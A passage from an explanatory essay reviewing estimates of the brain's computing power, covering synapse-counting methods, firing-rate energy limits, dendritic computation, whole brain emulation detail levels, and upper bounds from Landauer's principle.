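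Direct measurements of AI systems may also have reduced the demand for estimates based on the brain. When Moravec made his forecasts, there were no AI systems with broad abilities to measure, so the brain was the natural point of comparison. Forecasters can now give AI systems tasks, record which ones they complete and extrapolate from the results. A brain estimate with a ten-thousandfold range is less useful by comparison. This explanation is a guess based on timing, and it could only apply to recent years. Some demand remains, since *GATE* and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* both use a brain estimate.

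## Estimates from counting signals at synapses

The 10^15 FLOP/s that these recent papers borrow comes mainly from counting signals at synapses, which is the commonest way to estimate the brain's computing power. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × average firing rate × FLOPs per spike through synapse

Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives the number of spikes that pass through synapses each second. The last factor is the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to represent the effect of each of these spikes.

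Carlsmith uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each, so the estimate ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. For example, 10^14 synapses, one spike per second and 10 FLOPs per spike give 10^15 FLOP/s.

He calls this the mechanistic method because it means modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the brain's tasks. He concentrates on signals between cells because a process inside a neuron can affect those tasks only by changing the signals the neuron sends. A model that reproduces those signals accurately can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

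Most of the older estimates use the same formula with different numbers, so they don't confirm one another. If counting spikes through synapses is the wrong approach, they are all wrong. The formula also multiplies two averages, which is accurate only if busy neurons have about as many outgoing synapses as quiet ones. If the busiest neurons have more, the count is too low.

### How often neurons fire

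Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, but recordings from living animals usually show rates between 0.01 and 10. The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use averages of 1 to 10. He gives more weight to an argument based on energy use, which suggests a lower average.

After each spike, a neuron uses energy to pump ions back across its membrane, and the brain's energy supply is limited. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated how much energy a spike uses in the human cortex and how many spikes the cortex's supply could sustain. He got an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or about one every six seconds. When he chose values that all tended to understate the energy used per spike, he still got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

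AI Impacts also gives an average firing rate of 0.16 spikes per second for the cortex, and thinks an average much above 1 is unlikely there. Its range of 0.1 to 2 for the whole brain draws on other evidence as well. Carlsmith found that range reasonable but used 1 as his upper limit, partly because Lennie regarded 0.94 as an overestimate.

Earlier authors, who did not have Lennie's calculation, used much higher rates. Merkle and Mead assumed 10 spikes per second, Bostrom assumed 100 in a 1998 estimate, and Kurzweil assumed 200 in 1999. The recordings available to them were also probably biased toward high rates, because traditional methods tend to pick up the most active cells and miss neurons that rarely fire. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

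In his 2005 book, Kurzweil used a "reset time" of five milliseconds, which allows 200 signals per second. That rate is a limit on how fast a connection can work and is weak evidence of how often it does. His 1999 estimate multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. With an average of one spike per second, the same calculation gives 10^14.

The energy argument is the best evidence on the average firing rate, but Lennie's calculation is about the cortex, and most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. If the average for the whole brain were 10 spikes per second, the top of Carlsmith's range would rise to 10^18. He doubts the average is that high. He also notes that the number of synapses and the firing rate may not vary independently. Neurons with 10,000 synapses each might use too much energy to fire often, in which case the highest values of both would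 not occur together.

### What one operation covers

The simplest model uses one FLOP for each spike through a synapse. The computer stores the receiving neuron's voltage as a number and adds the synaptic weight to it when a spike arrives. Some estimates also include multiplying the weight by 1 if there is a spike and by 0 if there isn't, but multiplying by 1 changes nothing and a program can skip the zeros.

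Artificial neural networks need a multiplication at each connection because their units pass on numbers with many possible values, which people often compare to firing rates. Multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results takes two FLOPs per connection. A real neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so this comparison suggests less than two FLOPs per spike.

The arithmetic doesn't have to be very precise either. Most published estimates of how finely the brain distinguishes synaptic strengths or voltages are below 7 bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit operations would be enough, while a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

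A single addition leaves out the timing of a spike's effect. Channels in the receiving neuron open and then close over several milliseconds, so the effect builds up and fades. Two spikes that arrive close together may make the neuron fire when two spikes further apart would not. Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs per spike for this process alone. Two of the experts Carlsmith spoke to thought a model could summarise it with little computation or leave it out.

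Synapses are also unreliable. The chance that a spike releases any neurotransmitter ranges from under 10% at some synapses to over 90% at others. Modeling this randomness probably takes little computation, since a computer can draw a random number for each spike. But De Schutter considered it an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in more complicated ways. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOPs covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for complications like this one.

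The formula also assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving, which Carlsmith calls the sparse FLOPs assumption. Many people who simulate brains instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOPs per second, even if each update took only one FLOP. So the choice between counting spikes and counting time steps can change the estimate more than any of the biological details above.

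### Working out when a neuron fires

A model also has to determine whether the receiving neuron fires. Carlsmith estimates the computation for this separately because it may be significant, even though there are at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. If a synapse needs an update only when a spike arrives, it is updated about once a second or less, while a model neuron may need a thousand or more updates a second.

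| Model of a neuron | FLOPs per time step | Time step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | About 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | About 10^17 |

The ReLU is a simple unit from artificial neural networks that outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Izhikevich's model is a pair of equations that reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model represents the flow of different ions through the membrane, but its basic form treats the neuron as a single compartment, ignoring its shape.

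Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, partly because simpler models can predict real spikes fairly well. One with a varying firing threshold predicted about 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell (the main excitatory type in the cortex) and 82% of those of an interneuron. But experimenters had driven these cells by injecting current directly into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites. It is also unclear how good 82% is. Carlsmith points out that someone could predict a lot about a conversation from its volume and turn-taking without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

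Small circuits with known functions provide better tests. About 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives produce rhythms that control the stomach's muscles, and single-compartment models reproduce these rhythms well. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of part of the circuit and found that very different settings could produce nearly the same rhythm. This suggests that a model can be wrong in many details and still reproduce the rhythm. Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that the real circuit can also move smoothly between rhythms, which most of the models can't do.

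### Computation in the dendrites

All three models in the table leave out the shape of the dendrites. In a real neuron, inputs to the same branch don't always simply add up, and branches can produce their own spikes. One group recorded five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites of living animals as in the cell bodies. Kurzweil tried to allow for such effects in his 2005 book by counting 1,000 calculations each time a spike passes through a synapse. With about 10^16 of these signals per second, he got 10^19 calculations per second. A lower firing rate would reduce this total too.

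Amodei suggested a reason why dendrites might add much less. Suppose a simple neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP each, and then applies a nonlinear function that takes 10 FLOPs, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are split evenly among ten branches, each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear function. The cell body then adds the ten results and applies a final function. The total is 1,120 FLOPs, only 11% more. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more of these nonlinear steps than there are inputs, so in this example the total can rise by a factor of at most about 11.

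This argument works best for a model that already updates every input at every time step. If the model counts only spikes, a neuron with 1,000 inputs that each fire once a second receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. Giving the neuron 100 branches that each compute a 10-FLOP function every millisecond adds 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond, so the dendrites increase the computation about a thousandfold. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem but notes that many models use fewer branches and that it may be possible to compute the functions less often.

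The most striking evidence for a high figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (preprint 2019, published 2021). They trained artificial neural networks to predict the voltage and spikes of a detailed simulation of one pyramidal cell, millisecond by millisecond, from random inputs. The network that Carlsmith describes had seven layers with 128 channels each and accounted for about 95% of the variation in voltage. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the electrical effects of NMDA receptors, which respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate in a way that depends on the cell's voltage, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

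Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for every millisecond of the cell's activity. That is about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, which is 20,000 times the top of his range.

This scaling treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. According to Dettmers, about 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are granule cells, which have only about four dendrites each. But leaving them out would reduce the total by only a factor of two or three, which does little to weaken the case for a high figure.

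A better objection is that the network may be much larger than necessary. Beniaguev and colleagues described its size as an upper limit and thought that a smaller network might do the same job. They also required it to match the simulated cell very precisely, and nobody knows whether the brain's tasks depend on that precision. Even if predicting a neuron takes a large network, that doesn't show that the neuron can do everything the network can. Carlsmith compares this to using a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, which doesn't show that the hurricane can do what the supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a real pyramidal cell a task that a network of this size can perform, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple models of neurons leave out a great deal.

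Dettmers had reached a similar total, about 10^21 FLOP/s, in 2015. He argued that spikes in the dendrites make a single neuron resemble a convolutional network, a kind of artificial network common in image recognition. But he thought the cerebellum did almost all of the brain's computation, while Beniaguev and colleagues studied a cell from the cortex. Because the two estimates rest on claims about different cells, neither does much to confirm the other.

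### Learning and other signals

The brain can learn, so a model that matches it has to learn too. Some of the changes involved in learning are too rare to add much computation. In one study of adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the tiny spines that carry synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Changes in synaptic weights are more frequent. A simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to activity on both sides of it might take 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run one. A more elaborate model, which gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30.

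Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse for learning, which keeps the compute for learning within his overall range. But nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses, and he considers this one of the largest uncertainties in the method. Kording suggested to him that the brain might adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses. There are far more ion channels than synapses, so learning could require much more compute.

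Glial cells are about as numerous as neurons. Even if each took as much computing power to model as a neuron, including them would probably increase the total by less than a factor of two. One group of researchers estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which makes it unlikely that glia do most of the brain's computing. AI Impacts also expects them to increase the total by only a small factor. But a single human astrocyte, a star-shaped type of glial cell, may influence around two million synapses, so the number of cells could be a poor guide to their importance.

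Some of the slow chemical signals that neurons release into the space around them are also rare. At one kind of nerve ending, it may take about 400 spikes to release a single packet of neuropeptide.

Electrical synapses, which let ions pass directly from one neuron to another, are harder to dismiss. They work in a fraction of a millisecond, and a model may have to update them at every time step. If each needs a thousand updates per second, compared with about one for an ordinary synapse, they would have to be about a thousand times rarer to require no more computation in total. Carlsmith guesses that they don't matter much, mainly because neuroscientists seem to treat them as minor, which is weaker support than he has for leaving out most of the slow signals.

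### Reasons for a lower figure

The formula treats every synapse's signals as separately important, but groups of neurons may do the same work together. Recordings from living brains suggest that the activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons varies in only about ten independent ways, so a model might need to track ten quantities instead of thousands of cells. One explanation is that individual neurons are unreliable, so the brain may use many of them to represent what a digital computer can store as one number. Carlsmith thought such redundancy could greatly reduce the estimate, and said he would investigate it first if he had more time. However, laboratory tasks for animals are usually very simple, and neural activity may vary in more ways during harder tasks.

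Counting a chip's transistors can greatly overestimate its computing power. A V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second, so assuming one FLOP per transistor per cycle would give 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times its actual speed. Synapses may or may not be comparable to transistors in this respect, so estimates for the brain can't be corrected by the same factor.

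Brains also evolved under limits that engineers don't face. A brain has to fit inside a skull, run on very little energy, grow from a single cell and work with slow parts, and its basic design has to be a modification of an earlier one. Some of its complexity may exist only to cope with these limits. Dettmers argues instead that because brain tissue uses so much energy, evolution must have optimised it thoroughly, so it is naive to expect to do the same work with much less computing. But an energy-efficient design need not be efficient in FLOPs, since a neuron may use little energy to do something that a computer can only imitate with a lot of arithmetic.

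Some people are born without a cerebellum, which normally contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a few of them reportedly have only mild difficulties. Carlsmith does not lower his estimate to account for these cases. The cerebellum makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass and uses less than a tenth of its energy, and some tasks, such as surgery or calligraphy, probably depend on it.

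### How Carlsmith arrives at 10^15

Carlsmith lists many ways in which his range could be too low, but he argues that they tend to be right or wrong together, so the length of the list is weaker evidence that at least one is right. If synapses do elaborate computing that nobody can simplify, dendrites probably do too, and if one kind of simplification works, others probably will. He finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing. He also warns that it is generally easier to show that a given amount of computing is enough than to show that it is necessary.

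His best-guess median for the type of brain model he thinks best fits the evidence is around 10^15 FLOP/s. He thinks this is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. These probabilities are judgements rather than the results of a formula. The median is the midpoint of his range in orders of magnitude, and is also roughly the computing power needed to run Izhikevich's model for every neuron in the brain.

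His estimates for synapses, firing and learning have nearly the same range, but he says that his low and high values are neither principled nor fully independent, so the similarity does not show that three independent calculations agree. He began with one FLOP per spike through a synapse, then noticed that multiplying by 10 to 100 would cover many of the complications. The median is best read as an informed guess, made after a close look at the alternatives.

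### The same count at different costs

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, and Jacob Cannell, who replied to one of his posts on an online forum, agreed on how many spikes reach synapses but disagreed about what kind of computer could handle them. Byrnes narrowed the count to between 10^13 and 10^14 spikes through synapses per second. He considered 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit on what artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would need. An RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, performs about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

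Cannell accepted 10^14 as a reasonable central figure for the count, but thought that running a model of the brain on such a card would take closer to 10^17 FLOP/s. The card reaches its advertised speed by multiplying large tables of numbers, including the zeros. In the cortex, he argued, at most a tenth of the possible local connections exist, so a table for 10^14 real synapses needs about 10^15 entries. Processing the whole table 100 times a second takes 10^17 operations per second. Including connections that don't exist makes this ten times as much work as one FLOP per spike, and including the synapses that are idle at any given step multiplies the work by another hundred.

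He also thought the card's memory would be too slow. It would have to fetch about one byte for every FLOP, or 10^14 bytes per second, but it can fetch only about 10^12. A single brain model would therefore need about 100 cards.

Byrnes doubted that an AI would need such a large model. He compared the brain with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He estimated that running GPT-3 twice took about a tenth as many FLOPs as the brain's language areas use in 0.3 seconds, and he thought the two did roughly comparable amounts of useful thinking. Cannell estimated about 8 × 10^11 FLOPs for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12 for the language areas, which leaves no clear difference. Cannell added that GPT-3 had needed far more training data than a person does.

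Cannell's 10^17 is the computing power needed to run the brain's own sparse circuit on a chip that suits it badly. A chip that skipped the zeros could need much less, and Carlsmith regards such waste as an engineering problem rather than a basic feature of what the brain does. Byrnes's 10^14 depends on someone finding software that does the brain's work in a form that suits the chip. For judging whether a particular graphics card is fast enough, the thousandfold difference between the two estimates matters more than the remaining uncertainty about how often neurons fire.

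## Estimates from simulating the brain, and the energy limit

Counting spikes gives a fairly low estimate because it allows only a few operations for each signal at a synapse. Anyone who doubts that this is enough can add more biological detail to the model, but each addition requires more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, calculated how steeply the computing power needed rises with the level of detail. Their goal was to emulate the brain, which may take much more computing power than matching its performance.

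### The cost of each level of detail

At a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, a participant named John Fiala proposed a scale of eleven levels of detail. The coarsest level treats the mind as perhaps a few hundred modules, and the finest includes quantum interactions between molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom gave figures for eight of the levels, using the same multiplication each time:

FLOP/s = entities × FLOPs per entity per time step × time steps per second

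| Level of detail | Entities | FLOPs per entity per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| Spiking network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | 10^18 chemical concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| Distribution of protein complexes | 10^21 states | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
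| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

The model in the first row averages the activity of 100 million groups of neurons. The second has a separate model for every neuron (its entries actually multiply to 10^19). The third divides each neuron into thousands of short compartments and calculates the voltage and ion flow in each. The fourth adds the concentrations of about a hundred chemicals in every compartment, and the fifth adds proteins and their locations in the cell. The last follows every molecule separately.

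Shorter time steps account for much of the increase. A model of neuron populations can use 100 steps per simulated second, but molecules move so fast that a model of them needs a million billion. Between the last two rows, the number of entities rises ten-thousandfold and the number of steps rises a billionfold.

The memory needed rises more slowly because it doesn't depend on how often the computer updates the model. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 8,000 terabytes for the spiking network and 10,000 for the electrophysiology model, which needs only a quarter more memory but 10,000 times the processing speed. A computer could therefore have enough memory for a detailed model and still be far too slow to run it in real time.

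They called their entity counts and storage figures "quite debatable", and the electrophysiology row is also inconsistent. It lists 1,000 FLOPs per compartment for each millisecond, but its total of 10^22 FLOP/s assumes that many for each tenth of a millisecond. At the listed rate, the total should be 10^21. An appendix to the same report gives only 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the same 10^15 compartments (10^11 neurons with 10,000 each). That calculation uses 1,200 FLOPs per compartment per second, but the Hodgkin–Huxley model it refers to needs about 1,200 per millisecond. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, correctly converted this to 1.2 million FLOPs per compartment per second, which comes to about 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^15 compartments.

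### The workshop poll

The table doesn't show which row is right, so Sandberg and Bostrom relied on an informal poll of workshop participants, most of whom seemed to favour a level between the spiking network and the metabolome. AI Impacts takes its three emulation figures, 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s, from these levels.

Two participants were more optimistic about simpler models. Two others suggested that an emulation might need details of protein complexes, at least at first, but that a mature version could run mostly on spiking networks or electrophysiology. Fiala thought a model needs at least the spiking level to capture the differences between individual brains. He thought it would probably also need the chemistry of the metabolome level, or finer detail, to capture everything that ion channels, proteins and unreliable synapses contribute. Others thought that even individual differences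 would require electrophysiology.

The report doesn't give the number of votes or the wording of the question. Sandberg and Bostrom thank 13 participants, including Merkle and Freitas, who had published their own estimates, and the philosopher Toby Ord. The poll is weak evidence about the brain because the group was small and already interested enough in emulation to attend a workshop about it. It is even weaker evidence about matching the brain's task performance, because participants were considering what it would take to copy a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom also expected the first emulations to need more detail than later ones, since nobody would yet know what to leave out.

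### Two calculations from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues returned to the question 17 years later. They counted operations with a method that Skocik and Long published in 2014, which starts from the arithmetic needed to update a model neuron and the number of updates it needs per second. They still considered the requirements radically uncertain, with a range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. The same two figures appear in the first and fifth rows of the 2008 table.

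Better counting can't narrow that range much, because the main uncertainty is about what to count. Zanichelli and colleagues list direct electrical connections between neurons, specific proteins, glial cells and chemical signals among the features whose importance researchers still don't understand. They recommend collecting very detailed data on worms, fruit flies and young zebrafish first, then finding out which details a faithful model of each animal needs. The answers could help researchers decide what to include in a model of a mammal's brain.

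The other calculation has a narrower range but less support. In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo multiply 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second and by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs per spike to get 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They count roughly one FLOP per synapse for each spike, so this is another version of the synapse count.

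The result is so high because of the assumed firing rate. Ma and Guo assume that every neuron keeps spiking again as soon as it physically can. The brain could not supply enough energy for this. Sandberg, drawing on Lennie's work, says that an average above 3.1 spikes per second would take more energy than the brain normally uses, and he thinks even that limit is probably optimistic. With an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same multiplication gives about 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

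Ma and Guo's second method starts from the brain's memory, which they put at about 7.5 billion gigabytes. They assume that the brain goes through all of it every 50 milliseconds and that each FLOP involves three 64-bit numbers, which gives 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The memory figure assumes that the timing of a neuron's activity can carry information down to the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds. They suggest that the real limit for neurons may lie between a billionth of a billionth and a trillionth of a second. Their more conservative memory estimate, about 8 million gigabytes, would reduce the result to about 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The method can therefore give answers almost a thousandfold apart even without replacing the Planck time with a biologically realistic limit.

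### Simulations that people have run

Actual simulations provide a rough check on these calculations. In 2005, Izhikevich simulated a network of 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors running at 3 gigahertz. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days, or about 3.5 × 10^17 clock cycles across all the processors. If each cycle did about one operation, the total was within a factor of three of the table's 10^18 for a spiking network. The comparison is loose because the processors used some of those cycles to regenerate the network's connections.

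A more detailed simulation, run on an IBM supercomputer by 2006, had 22 million neurons of six compartments each and 11 billion synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom report that it used 11.5 trillion FLOP/s, or 1,045 per synapse. But the simulation ran almost 6,000 times slower than real time, and the figure per synapse leaves that out. Running it in real time would have taken about 6 million FLOP/s per synapse. Scaled up to 10^15 synapses, that is about 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s, close to the electrophysiology row. (The 11.5 trillion is the machine's nominal speed, so the program probably did fewer useful operations.)

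Simpler neurons and better programming made simulations much faster. In 2007 another group simulated 8 million of Izhikevich's simple neurons, with 6,300 synapses each, only ten times slower than real time. Their program updated synapses efficiently and grouped the messages between processors.

Simulators can also save work in the way Carlsmith's count assumes, by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula for the cost of simulating one second in this way:

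cost = (cost per neuron update × neurons ÷ time step) + (cost per spike delivered × spikes through synapses per second)

A simulation might have 10^11 neurons, each with 10,000 synapses and firing once per second on average, and advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. For each simulated second, the computer would make 10^15 neuron updates and deliver 10^15 spikes to synapses. Updating every synapse at every step would take 10^19 updates.

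According to Zanichelli and colleagues, by 2025 researchers had used large clusters of graphics processors to run simulations with nearly as many neurons as a human brain, though with simplified biology. A single graphics processor could simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system.

The size of such a model is weak evidence that it works like a brain. In 2008, builders of large models usually drew their neurons' properties at random from chosen distributions, because they had no scan to copy. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe models as severely short of data. These simulations provide evidence about how much computing power it takes to run particular equations, but they don't establish that those equations are sufficient or necessary for the brain's tasks.

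### Why simulating something can cost more than what it computes

In the table's last row, simulating a single molecule takes 1,000 FLOPs per step at 10^15 steps per second, or 10^18 FLOP/s. This equals the table's figure for a spiking network the size of the whole brain. The figure is so high because the simulation tracks the molecule's movements in very small steps. Simulating every molecule in a drop of water this way would take far more computing power, but that wouldn't mean the drop computes more than a brain.

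Chips have the same problem, as the transistor-level simulation of the MOS 6502 showed. People who write programs to imitate old computers normally avoid it by reproducing what the processor and memory do to the stored information and ignoring the currents in the circuits. But the detail needed depends on what the program has to reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that imitating an analogue video effect may require a detailed simulation of the electronics.

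Ignoring the currents works because a computer's logic doesn't depend on small changes in them. Physicists call it scale separation when they can predict what happens at a large scale without following everything at a smaller one. Lasers also have this property, since their light can be modelled accurately without tracking individual atoms. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation because small swirls affect large ones.

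Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions. One possible place is the synapse, where a simple rule for the effect of a signal might replace the chemistry that produces it. Another is between individual molecules and their concentrations. They think it less likely that a model could skip individual neurons and represent only small columns of cortex. They say that emulating a whole brain is infeasible if there is no such separation.

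The large amount of computing power needed to simulate a brain in detail is evidence that matching the brain takes that much only if less detailed simulations leave out something the brain needs for its tasks. Until someone shows that they do, 10^25 FLOP/s is what one way of copying a brain requires, and another way may require much less.

### Landauer's principle

The limit method, as Carlsmith calls it, uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper bound on how much computing of a certain kind the brain could be doing. It doesn't require choosing a level of detail.

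In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. When a machine resets a bit that could be either 0 or 1 to 0, two possible states become one, so the machine's entropy, a measure of disorder, falls. Total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much, normally because the machine gives off heat. The minimum energy per bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693.

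The brain runs at about 310 kelvins and uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. The calculation has two steps:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

If Landauer's principle holds, the brain can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) uses a lower power figure, 10 watts, and gets 3 × 10^21.

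Sandberg got a higher ceiling, 1.6 × 10^22, because he gave the minimum energy at body temperature as 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, less than half the correct value. He may have used a base-10 logarithm in the formula instead of the natural one, which would give his figure. The error makes his ceiling about 2.4 times too high, which matters little when the estimates differ by factors of a thousand or more.

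The physicist Jess Riedel told Carlsmith that the principle is disputed in the literature, and that whether its assumptions hold in the real world is a subtle question. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), he also mentioned rare situations in which a system can lower its entropy by expending something other than energy, such as angular momentum, but he did not think these were relevant to the brain.

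### From erased bits to FLOPs

To turn the upper limit on erased bits into an upper limit on FLOP/s, one has to assume that a computer could do the brain's tasks with no more than about one FLOP for each bit the brain erases.

There is a reasonable case for this, because erasing one bit is a very small piece of computing. A simple logic gate that turns two bits into one loses information, and the circuit that performs a FLOP contains many gates. If the brain works through a series of small steps that each lose at least one bit, allowing one FLOP per bit is generous. An ordinary computer that adds two 32-bit numbers and keeps only the 32-bit result can lose 32 bits in one FLOP. A brain that did arithmetic this way could perform only about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

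But a process that erases no information can still be hard to calculate. A pendulum swinging in a vacuum loses almost no energy, yet a computer has to keep doing arithmetic to predict its position. Engineers have also designed reversible computers, which keep enough information to run each step backwards and so avoid the minimum energy use that comes with erasing information. If the brain did much of its work in a similar way, its energy use would put no firm limit on the FLOPs needed to imitate it.

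Carlsmith asked specialists about this argument. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought it reasonable to use Landauer's principle to limit the number of bits the brain erases, but he was more cautious about going further, partly because so little is known about which brain processes matter for thinking (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank*, 2020). David Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute, expected evolution to have made the brain very energy-efficient. But he said that we are "basically clueless" about how it computes, and so can't even state precisely how it balances energy against performance (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020).

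The assumption of one FLOP per bit seems more likely than not to be safe, because neurons lose a lot of energy as heat and don't look like reversible machines. It is still an assumption about how the brain works, and the laws of physics don't guarantee it.

### How far below the ceiling the brain might be

The calculation also wrongly assumes that the brain uses all its energy to erase bits, and uses the least energy possible for each one. According to Lennie's energy budget, which Sandberg quotes, spikes use about 13% of the brain's energy, and releasing and recycling neurotransmitters, together with moving calcium, uses about 1%. Much of the rest keeps cells alive and ready to fire. Counting only that 14% lowers the upper limit to about 10^21 bits per second.

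The brain could erase far fewer bits than the ceiling allows. Sandberg cites a study of a simple model neuron that found a loss of about one bit per spike. If 10^11 neurons each fire once per second, the brain loses about 10^11 bits per second. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* gives a similarly low figure of 10^12 bits per second, assuming 10 spikes per second per neuron and one irreversible change per spike, with the rest of the work done reversibly. Both figures are around ten orders of magnitude below the ceiling, so the ceiling is no guide to the brain's likely requirements.

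Another approach is to divide the brain's power by the energy needed for something neurons are known to do. For one of his 1989 estimates, Merkle assumed 10 watts of usable power and 5 × 10^-15 joules for a signal to jump from one gap in an axon's insulation to the next. This gave 2 × 10^15 jumps per second, which he thought was about equal to the number of synapse operations per second. The physicist Karlheinz Meier assumed 10^-10 joules per spike and 10^-14 joules per signal at a synapse. At 10^11 spikes and 10^15 synaptic signals per second, spikes and synaptic signals each use 10 watts, which together equal the brain's 20 watts.

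These calculations give plausible numbers of events, but they can't show how many FLOPs to count for each event. Meier's even split also fits badly with Lennie's budget, in which spikes use about 13 times as much energy as activity at synapses.

### What the ceiling implies for the high estimates

The table's estimate for a spiking network, 10^18 FLOP/s, is thousands of times below the energy limit of 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The estimate for electrophysiology, 10^22, is slightly above the limit. The estimate for the metabolome is more than a thousand times above it, and the one for single molecules exceeds it by a factor of about 10^21.

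None of this makes those emulations physically impossible, because a computer can use much more power than a brain, and a simulation can do far more work than the system it copies. But if one FLOP per erased bit is enough, matching what the brain can do doesn't require 10^25 FLOP/s. A copy accurate down to the brain's chemistry might still require that much.

The energy limit is a bigger problem for very high estimates of what the brain itself computes. The philosopher Paul Thagard suggested in 2002 that the brain's computing elements might be as numerous as its protein molecules, and Sandberg and Bostrom list his estimate as 10^23 FLOP/s. The highest figure in their list, 10^28, comes from a 2006 estimate by Jack Tuszynski. He treated the units of microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape, as bits that switch within about a nanosecond. If each of those 10^28 operations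 erased one bit, the brain would need at least 30 million watts, so either most of the operations are reversible or the brain isn't doing them.

Other high estimates fall below the energy limit, including Dettmers's 10^21 FLOP/s and the 2 × 10^21 that Carlsmith calculated from the work of Beniaguev and colleagues. The limit therefore can't be used to choose between those figures and Carlsmith's 10^15.

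Fitting within the energy limit is also poor evidence that an estimate is right. Ma and Guo calculate that 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, with 128 bits erased per FLOP, would take at least 2.37 watts. The brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, so they conclude that it is 79% efficient and treat this as support for their estimate. But the efficiency figure assumes that the estimate is correct. An estimate a thousand times lower would also fit within 3 watts and would imply a less efficient brain.

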